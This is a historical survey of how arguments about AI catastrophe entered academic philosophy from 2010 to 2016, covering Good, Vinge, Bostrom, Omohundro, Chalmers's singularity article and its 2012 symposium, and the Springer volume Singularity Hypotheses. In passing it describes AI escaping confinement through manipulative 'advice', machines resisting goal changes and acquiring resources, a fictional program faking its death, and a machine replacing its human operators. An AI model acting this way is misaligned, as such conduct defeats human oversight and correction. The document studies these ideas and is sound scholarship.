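# Early academic venues for AI risk arguments in philosophy, 2010 to 2016

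## Where arguments about AI catastrophe appeared before 2010

Between 2010 and 2016, a few philosophy journals, conferences and edited books became the first academic venues for the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The argument was about fifty years old by then. Its defenders had developed it mostly on mailing lists, in magazines and at privately organised meetings, where professional philosophers and computer scientists could safely ignore it.

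The place of publication mattered more for this argument than for most, because no experiment could settle it and it rested on a chain of conditional claims about machines that did not yet exist. Readers who could not test every claim had to rely on other signs, such as whether specialists had vetted the paper and whether competent opponents had replied. The subject also had a poor reputation. The astronomer Martin Rees took the danger of human extinction seriously, yet in 2003 he placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, two well-known forecasters of superhuman machines, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) quote the remark in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, which appeared in a book that Rees co-edited.

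### Good's argument of 1965

The statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in the book series *Advances in Computers*. The argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
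4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) explains why the process should repeat. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can build one more intelligent than any that humans could build. If humans built the first machine, its successor must therefore be more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to the successor, as long as every machine in the sequence does what it is capable of.

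A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable successor.

Good raises the danger only in his proviso, and his paper is otherwise hopeful. It opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The blog post flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces that line and Good's comment, straight after the proviso, that people seldom made the point outside science fiction. Some later writers left out the proviso. Chalmers ended his quotation just before it, and so did the guest editor who introduced the commentaries on Chalmers's article in 2012. Chalmers still discussed the dangers, but a reader who knows Good only from the shortened quotation would see an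 unconditional forecast of progress.

Good returned to the condition more than once. Luke Muehlhauser, later a MIRI author, collected the passages in a timeline he posted to the forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1959 Good had already written that the explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained why people could not count on switching off the power. The machine might recommend older men with no fear of losing their jobs as its operators, and eventually replace them with robots. He wanted someone to start an association to consider the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

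### Magazines, mailing lists and two institutes

That discussion took place outside universities. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, did the most to spread the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he called "the Singularity". That term is older than "intelligence explosion" and looser, since people also use it for wider forecasts of accelerating technology. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in the wider sense in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. In his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dates his first use of it in print to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983.

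*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) is the essay that most later authors cite. In it, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He thought a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

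Vinge then argued that the obvious remedies would fail. Against physical confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely find "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. He expected that building rules into the machine's mind strict enough to make it safe would also make it less able, and that competition would then favour the dangerous versions. (Scholarly work on building moral principles or moral reasoning into machines is called machine ethics.) Bans, he argued, would only ensure that someone else built such machines first. He named human extinction as one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening.

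Philosophers were still debating recognisably the same arguments twenty years later. Vinge made them at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, and a slightly changed version ran in *Whole Earth Review*, a general magazine. Philosophers would not have looked in either place for arguments to answer.

The Extropians email list followed in 1991. It carried hundreds of discussions in which, according to lukeprog, people first proposed ideas that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Subscribers agreed to keep the early exchanges private, so outsiders could not cite them. In *FAQ*, posted to the list in August 1998, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a superintelligence "greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", and he published a nearly identical definition in a journal article that year.

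Two organisations grew up around these discussions. One was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It first meant to build a safe advanced AI itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) describes its later aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

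Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including threats from advanced AI. Its early publications included a 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces in detail how a particular brain works.

### The scholarly exceptions

In 2010 Chalmers, already one of the best-known philosophers of mind, wrote that academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not shown the great interest in the singularity that one might expect. The discussion had gone on in internet forums, popular books and media, and workshops that the Singularity Institute organised. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, and he thought their resistance "a shame". His own work on the subject was also prompted from outside academia,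 by an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York.

Chalmers had some reason to describe the field as empty, since that helped justify his own article. But the exceptions he listed in a footnote are limited. Douglas Hofstadter had organised symposia at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and FHI had held some relevant events. The writings Chalmers listed were by academics but did not always appear in academic venues. The economist Robin Hanson's 2008 piece, for instance, ran in the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

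Bostrom supplied two of the exceptions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated an upper bound for the human brain of roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5 × 10³ synapses each, 10² signals a second and 5 bits a signal. An estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, based on the retina, gave 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between about 2015 and 2024. Because the argument is about timing, the paper counts as early scholarship on superintelligence but hardly as scholarship on catastrophe, and Muehlhauser left it off his timeline for that reason.

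Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it could turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would resist any attempt to change this goal because it would judge every option by the goal it already had, and changing that goal would make paperclips less likely.

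In 2012, in the journal *Minds and Machines*, Bostrom turned the first half of this thought into the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. In the 2003 paper, he thought superintelligence could help with other existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential), and he concluded that humanity should build it, with great care, as soon as possible. The literature on existential risks of every kind was tiny too. Bostrom (2009) counted three serious books and one major paper in recent years.

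The 2003 paper was six pages long and appeared in a conference volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics. Its ten references included a web page by Yudkowsky, a discussion in *Extropy Online* and Vinge's magazine essay. A major academic publisher reprinted the paper in 2009 in a book called *Science Fiction and Philosophy*.

The other two exceptions date from 2008, and both came from outside the universities. Omohundro (2008) presented *The Basic AI Drives* at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis that March. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform across many domains as humans do, and the term also names a research community formed around that aim. Omohundro argued that a system with harmless goals can still do harm. A goal-seeking system has reason to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, avoid damage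 and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them.

Bostrom later reworked the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue similar intermediate goals, such as gaining resources. The idea had appeared earlier in fiction. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, a computer worm learns to protect itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death to grow in secret.

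Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) filled 38 pages of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky argued that people picture any intelligence as humanlike, although human minds are a tiny fraction of the minds that are possible. He feared an ordinary path to disaster, in which researchers pile up algorithms that work, without understanding why the whole system works, and believe without good reason that the result will be friendly. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) apologised for reasoning so much from his own perspective because, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite".

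An Oxford University Press book is a serious academic venue, but one of its editors already thought the subject deserved attention, and Omohundro spoke to people who had gathered because they wanted to build general AI. Neither publication shows that the argument could persuade a sceptical referee.

### Four routes into print

An author who wanted to bring this argument into the academic literature had roughly four ways to do it, and in each, a different person could reject the work.

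A refereed submission is an unsolicited paper that the editor sends to specialists, usually anonymous, who can recommend rejection. They look for errors and for a contribution to a debate they recognise. The second test was probably the harder one for papers on AI catastrophe while there was so little to cite. It became easier once there were published positions to argue against. In 2015, for example, the philosopher John Danaher objected in *Minds and Machines* to views that Bostrom had already published.

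A guest editor picks the theme of an invited special issue and approaches the contributors. Referees may still read the papers, but they don't decide whether the subject belongs in the journal. The issue therefore depends heavily on the guest editor's judgement and contacts.

Some journals publish a long target article followed by commentaries and a reply from the author, which focuses public scrutiny on one paper. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recounts that he and Chalmers agreed to do this for Chalmers's article at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. Awret wanted commentaries from futurists and science fiction writers as well as philosophers and AI researchers, and he received enough, invited and submitted, to fill two issues. This format favors range and willingness to argue, and commentators can publish in a philosophy journal without having written anything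 that would have been accepted as a standalone article.

In an edited volume, the editors choose the chapters and a publisher approves the book. How closely anyone referees the individual chapters varies a great deal, and readers can learn little about it from the publisher's name. Conference proceedings are a common variant, in which a programme committee has usually done some of the selection beforehand. Eden, Moor and colleagues brought advocates and critics together in *Singularity Hypotheses*, an edited volume published by Springer. Their online reading list for the project, *References*, suggests they had little academic writing to start from. Alongside works by Good and Turing, it includes three of Alvin Toffler's popular books, an unpublished manuscript by Bostrom and a television programme on YouTube.

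The routes overlap because one conference can produce both a special issue and a proceedings volume. The philosopher Vincent C. Müller, for example, organised the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) conferences from 2011. He also edited the 2014 issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI, Taylor and Francis) that came out of AGI-Impacts, FHI's December 2012 conference in Oxford on the impacts and risks of AGI.

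| Date | Venue | Form | Organiser or editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies*: Chalmers's article | Journal article, later a target article | n/a |
| 2011 | First PT-AI conference, Thessaloniki | Conference | Müller |
| 2012 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies*: two issues on Chalmers | Commentaries on a target article | Awret |
| 2012 | *Minds and Machines*: issue with Bostrom's paper on intelligence and goals | Special issue | Müller |
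| 2012 | *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer) | Edited volume | Eden and colleagues |
| December 2012 | AGI-Impacts, Oxford | Conference | FHI |
| 2013 | Thessaloniki proceedings (Springer) | Edited volume | Müller |
| 2013 | Second PT-AI conference, Oxford | Conference | Müller |
| 2014 | JETAI: issue on the risks of general AI | Special issue | Müller |
| 2015 | *Minds and Machines*: Danaher's objection to Bostrom | Journal article | n/a |
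| 2016 | *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (CRC Press) | Edited volume | Müller |
| 2016 | Papers from the second PT-AI conference (Springer) | Edited volume | Müller |

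## The singularity debate in a philosophy journal and a Springer book, 2010 to 2012

Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky had already described most of the dangers in Chalmers's 2010 article, and Chalmers acknowledged that others had discussed his main themes many times. He added rigour by setting out the case for an intelligence explosion as numbered premises in a philosophy journal, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to deny a premise, and could see what else denying it would commit them to.

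### From AI to AI++

In the article, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which Chalmers places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries (the equivalence premise).
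2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters there will be AI+ within decades (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++ within decades (the amplification premise).
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ within centuries.

Chalmers chose the long timescale out of caution. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

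Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which will result in AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Philosophers such as John Searle had objected that a machine could imitate human behaviour perfectly and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a system that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it has a mind.

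The extension premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Neither human reproduction nor brain emulation is obviously extendible. Improving the way people conceive does not make their children more intelligent, and beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But people can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or an artificial evolutionary process. Chalmers expects AI to come from an extendible method, or from a method such as emulation that would soon help people find one.

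For the amplification premise, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ can build an AIₙ₊₁ that is better by at least δ, the series passes any finite level and eventually reaches AI++. Chalmers also allows δ to be a ratio. With a gain of 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

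This induction needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without it, the gains can shrink with each generation. If they fell from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average human designs nothing of importance. This single example is suggestive, but it gives little evidence about whether the pattern would continue for dozens of generations of machines. The philosopher David Thorstad later pressed the same weakness in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions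 that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had supported well enough.

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers restates the argument for any capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G that a system x can give to a system it builds. Chalmers assumes that humans can build something with more G than they have, and that G′ rises at least in proportion to G. If the first machine has δ times the human level of G, each machine can then build one with at least δ times its own level, and G grows geometrically. He grants that linking G to the capacities people care about, among which he lists creating weapons and taking over the world, requires a separate argument.

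A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, and motivational ones, such as a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely. The definition has to be this narrow because the conclusion would be almost trivial if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater. Diminishing returns, for example, would make the amplification premise false rather than count as a defeater.

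The clause also means that Chalmers never forecasts superintelligence outright. He allows that people may decide against building it, but doubts that a ban could hold indefinitely. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to stop such research, because a foreign power might then develop superintelligence first.

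### Hume, Kant and the values of machines

Chalmers discusses danger mainly in the middle of the article, under the heading of "negotiating" the singularity. He writes that if a powerful AI+ or AI++ has the wrong values, people can expect disaster by their own standards, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone. If it values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, humans cannot expect to survive in the long run. If it values all conscious or intelligent life equally, humans' chances of survival are "at best unclear".

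How worried one should be about the singularity depends partly on whether rationality constrains values, which philosophers have long disputed. David Hume held that values are independent of rationality, so a system could value anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis of 2012 is close to this view. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

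If Hume was right, a machine's intelligence does not protect humans. Its designers have to give it acceptable values at the start and make sure every later generation of machines keeps them. They can at least hope to succeed, because greater intelligence gives a machine no reason to abandon its original values.

If Kant was right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject its designers' values as irrational. That would make it harder to control, but its new values might be better than theirs, and Chalmers imagines a "morality explosion" alongside the intelligence explosion. He cautions that intelligence may not bring the kind of rationality Kant had in mind, which may already have had morality built into it. Even if intelligence does constrain values, it may not push them towards morality. Awret, the guest editor of the symposium on the article, counted the self-rewriting machines proposed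 by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as Kantian because they can revise their own values, even if they one day decide to rid the planet of sentient animals. In that case, the designers would have lost control of the machine's values without the machine becoming moral.

Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view without being certain, and most of his practical advice fits it. He preferred AI based on human brains, since emulated or enhanced humans would probably keep human values. Failing that, he wanted designers to give machines values friendly to humans and to make the earliest machines strongly averse to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He treated Yudkowsky's goal of provably friendly AI as an ideal and thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to come about that way. He also admitted that commercial or military competition might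 lead developers to ignore all these constraints.

In a footnote to his 2010 journal article, Chalmers refers readers to a fuller treatment of machine values, the central safety problem. This is Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length text self-published on the Singularity Institute's website, which describes the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. Chalmers also cites Omohundro and some academic work on machine ethics, but says that Yudkowsky's document covers most of the issues in much more depth.

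### The symposium of 2012

Awret printed 13 commentaries on the article in each of the journal's two special issues, and the second also carried Chalmers's reply. Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the 28 authors. The others included an economist, a neuroscientist, a physicist, a psychiatrist, two writers and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute. He also sorted the articles by their main subject:

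| Main subject | Articles | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there will be AI or a singularity | 12 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McCorduck, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky, Prinz, Schmidhuber, Shulman and Bostrom, Tipler |
| How to make a singularity go well | 3 | Goertzel, Hanson, Yampolskiy |
| What a singularity would be like | 3 | Hutter, Shanahan, Voorhees |
| Consciousness | 3 | Brown, Dennett, Kurzweil |
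| Personal identity | 3 | Blackmore, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton |
| Links with other fields | 2 | Broderick, Steinhart |

Only three of the 26 articles were mainly about avoiding a bad outcome. Six were about consciousness or whether a person could survive being copied onto a computer. Chalmers suspected that his earlier work, or the name of the journal, had drawn some commentators to consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set the singularity aside and spent most of his article disputing Chalmers's theory of consciousness.

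Chalmers counted four articles that endorsed the singularity as likely, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that rejected it. These counts are a poor guide to academic opinion, since Awret had invited many of the authors and the rest had chosen to write on the topic.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman machine with surveillance powers, to hold off the singularity until people understood it better. Chalmers found the idea worth considering but argued that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so by the time one is ready, someone will probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI. He thought that only a vast, coordinated project could avoid this, and that a single breakaway group could ruin it. Roman Yampolskiy's article was about ways to confine an AI.

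Dennett and the AI researcher Drew McDermott both thought there were more important things to discuss than the singularity. Dennett named people's dependence on the internet, and McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if others matter more. He wrote that if there were even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. A sceptic about the rest of the article could accept this modest claim.

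### Objections and replies

McDermott objected to the amplification premise by arguing that if each gain in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the total gain approaches a limit, however many generations there are. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine in his sequence must be better than its creator by at least a fixed amount δ. His definitions do exclude it, but they do not show that any real machine could keep producing gains of that size. Chalmers accepted that one could question this ability, but said that McDermott's formal point gave no reason to.

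McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI is extendible without limit. According to Awret, McDermott doubted that programming or artificial evolution could be extended as required, and he pointed out that hardware breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable. Chalmers answered that he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which requires only a small extension. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to think of new methods. This reply saves the extension premise, but it makes the argument depend even more on the proportionality thesis.

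The journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper after a misunderstanding with the editors, as Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute noted in a footnote to a book chapter that same year. McDermott also wrote a follow-up report. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that the two classes are probably different but denied that this matters. McDermott's version of an extendible method has to produce programs that quickly solve every problem of a given size in a very hard class. An intelligence explosion only needs programs that improve until they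 far outperform humans, who cannot solve all those problems quickly either.

Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, argued from the state of AI at the time that human-level AI was a long way off. He also argued that nobody could design a system more intelligent than humans without complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that "a long way off" might still mean within centuries. He added that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, or use a learning process to produce intelligence they had not designed directly.

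According to Awret, Aleksander also argues that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design, which directly challenges the proportionality thesis. Chalmers does not discuss this argument in his reply to Aleksander, and elsewhere in the same reply he regrets that none of the commentators focused on the thesis. If Awret's summary is fair, at least one commentator had raised the objection that Chalmers most wanted to hear.

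A better test of the thesis came from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley, who suggested to Chalmers that Good's argument would work equally well for teaching. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity, would be better at teaching teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers thought the likely flaw was that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good has to explain why designing machines is different. One possible answer is that machine designers, unlike teachers, can replace the "brain" they are trying to improve.

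The philosopher Jesse Prinz used Bostrom's argument about simulated worlds to argue against the singularity. If superintelligent beings are likely to exist, he argued, they have probably run many simulations of creatures like us, so we are probably living in one. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, as scientists' simulations do now, and that the creators could seal them well enough to have little to fear. Prinz added that disease, weapons or environmental damage might destroy humanity first. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not". He did not need to settle the matter, because his conclusion holds only in the absence of defeaters and such a disaster would count as one. Prinz could therefore be right that humanity is doomed without contradicting any of Chalmers's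 premises.

The symposium changed Chalmers's mind on one point. Shulman and Bostrom examined the argument that humans should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did. Even if evolution produced intelligent life on only one planet in a billion billion, observers on that planet would see that it had succeeded, so their existence is weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom thought that cases where intelligence evolved separately on Earth, as in octopuses, could partly restore the argument. Chalmers agreed, but decided to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on brain emulation.

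### Singularity Hypotheses

The other early academic venue for the debate was *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book that the computer scientist Amnon Eden and the philosophers James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart published with Springer in 2012. In their overview, Eden and colleagues ask whether the singularity is "Existential risk or cultist fantasy?" They wanted a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture" that scientists could take seriously, so they had sent prospective authors 15 questions, including what evidence could refute the hypothesis and what conditions would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

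After the overview, the book has 19 chapters in four parts. Authors in the first part argue that machine superintelligence is likely. Those in the second discuss what such machines would value and what dangers would follow. The third part is about humans who become superintelligent through enhancement or brain emulation, and the fourth presents sceptical views. Seventeen of the chapters have at least one short commentary by another writer directly after them. The contents page for *The Singularity Hypothesis* on Steinhart's website lists 21 commentaries.

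The Springer book covered danger much more than the journal did. All five chapters in its second part are about danger, as are at least two in the first. In one of those two, the computer scientist Itamar Arel argued that conflict with humans is inevitable if engineers build general AI that learns from rewards. In the second part, the economist James Miller suggested that a company close to building a superintelligence might have financial incentives to make it unfriendly on purpose.

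### Muehlhauser and Salamon against Hanson

In the opening chapter, *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow. They also argue that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything humans value, while a controlled one would benefit humans enormously. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals efficiently across many domains, which leaves out consciousness and avoids comparison with human minds.

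They admit how little anyone knows about when AI will arrive. One of their models is a coin tossed once a year, with heads meaning that AI arrives. By 2012, 56 years after the Dartmouth conference that founded the field, every toss had come up tails. If the chance of heads were 90 per cent a year, the probability of that run would be 10⁻⁵⁶. At 10 per cent a year it would be about 0.3 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would be better than even, so the record gives little basis for choosing between a wait of decades and one of centuries. The model assumes that the chance never changes, which is unrealistic for a field that makes progress. They use it only as a starting point, and they call their own estimate for the century reasonable but not scientific.

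Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for rapid growth after human-level AI relies less on Good's induction than on practical advantages of software. People could copy an AI together with everything it had learned, run it on faster hardware and edit it directly. They compare this copying to the way the pharmacy chain CVS can copy an improvement in its prescription system to more than 4,000 stores.

They also explain why progress might speed up suddenly, a point they credit to the economist Robin Hanson. If machines do part of the work of designing AI almost instantly and humans do the rest at their usual pace, raising the machines' share from 50 to 51 per cent reduces the human part by only a fiftieth. Raising it from 98 to 99 per cent halves the human part, and at 100 per cent no human work remains to slow progress.

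Muehlhauser and Salamon then argue that extinction is the default outcome. Machines with almost any goal would seek resources, as Omohundro had argued, and humans and the things they value are made of usable material. Specifying human values exactly would be very hard, and teaching them by reward and punishment would be no easier. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore recommend "differential intellectual progress", which means solving the problems of AI safety faster than those of making AI more capable.

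In a two-page reply, Hanson argues that nothing in Muehlhauser and Salamon's worry depends on the descendants being artificial or even intelligent. He argues that human capacities have grown at an increasing rate throughout history, and that values have changed faster as a result. Older people therefore increasingly share their lives with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon want a guarantee, and Hanson calls people who would give up growth to get one "value totalitarians". He doubts that their plan is feasible, because either every team building AI must agree on good values, or the first to succeed must have good values and then stop all the others. He is wary of the concentrated power this would take, but concedes that the option deserves consideration.

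He had made much the same case in the journal, where he proposed handling the conflict through law, with older generations paying younger ones to honour contracts. Chalmers replied there that humans might have nothing to offer far more powerful machines, which might have little reason to respect human law. He pointed to what has happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon answered the journal article in a footnote to their chapter, arguing that earlier conflicts between generations could wipe out particular peoples, but this one could end the human species.

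Those answers are good if the gap in power opens quickly. If it opens slowly, Hanson's comparison with ordinary generations is much more plausible, and neither side could show how quickly it would open. Hanson has the stronger argument about power. Muehlhauser and Salamon write that a friendly AI with enough of a head start could permanently prevent anyone from building an unsafe one. They present this as a benefit, but it is the sort of control Hanson feared.

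### Yudkowsky and Colin Allen

Yudkowsky's chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, closes the part of the book about danger. He again argues, as in his 2008 chapter, that artificial minds need not resemble human ones, and Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox support this view in their own chapter. If they are right, a designer cannot rely on a machine to share unstated human assumptions, such as that making people happy does not include drugging them, so someone has to work out which assumptions matter and build them in.

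The editors gave the reply to Colin Allen, a philosopher and co-author with Wendell Wallach of the machine ethics book *Moral Machines* (2009). Allen was a sensible choice of critic. He and Wallach also replied together to Omohundro's chapter. Machine ethicists wanted the limited machines that engineers could soon build to be able to make some moral decisions, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to settle the values of a machine that nobody would be able to correct later. A robot that usually behaved well would be progress for the machine ethicists, but behaving well only most of the time could be a fatal failure in the machine Yudkowsky had in mind. Until then, machine ethicists and people working on Yudkowsky's problem had mostly published in different places.

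### The sceptics

Most of the book's sceptics criticised a different argument, which the editors call the Argument from Acceleration. According to this argument, technological progress has long been speeding up and will continue to do so for at least several more decades, with results so great that they transform human bodies, minds and societies. Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the argument, expected this transformation around 2045. The forecaster Theodore Modis answered that technologies follow S-shaped curves, which look exponential for a while and then level off. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argued that progress was already slowing down.

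The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether belief in the singularity was science. She classed it as a kind of millenarianism, the expectation that a total transformation of the world is near, and used Kurzweil as her main example. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared belief in the singularity to fideism, the religious position that faith does not need evidence or reason.

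This may well be fair criticism of people who extend a curve and then look forward to immortality, but it is much less effective against the argument for catastrophe. Muehlhauser and Salamon explicitly do not assume the continuation of Moore's law (the regular doubling of components on a chip), exponential trends or accelerating progress in AI. Chalmers also thought that hardware trends were a poor guide. An argument with numbered premises can be judged on the reasons for and against it, whatever its defenders' motives.

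Selmer Bringsjord did offer such a reason in the journal symposium. Computer theorists rank machines by what they can compute in principle. Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher rank, so a series that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. Chalmers replied that intelligence is not the same as rank. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all have the same rank despite their different intelligence, and systems much more intelligent than Einstein may share it too. If human brains have a higher rank, they must use some natural process that computers lack, and engineers might learn to use it too. This reply seems to defeat that form of the argument. Bringsjord and his co-authors still made their charge of fideism in the book.

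The editors chose committed believers in the singularity to answer most of the sceptics in that part of the book. Vinge and Michael Anissimov, both advocates, replied to Bringsjord and his co-authors. Vinge and Kurzweil replied to Modis, and Vinge also replied to a report from a panel of AI researchers who doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming. Yudkowsky replied to Plebe and Perconti. Proudfoot's accusation of religious thinking was one of the few exceptions. Francis Heylighen, whom Chalmers had listed among the seven firm sceptics in the journal, replied to her.

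### The two formats compared

Because every contributor to the journal had the same article to respond to, readers can match the objections to its premises and see which ones Chalmers answered. Commentators did not have to engage with his arguments, though, and Chalmers judged that only three of the seven firm sceptics had done so in detail. Those three had no chance to respond to his reply. The article also set the symposium's agenda, and since only a limited part of it dealt with danger, the subject took up a small part of the symposium.

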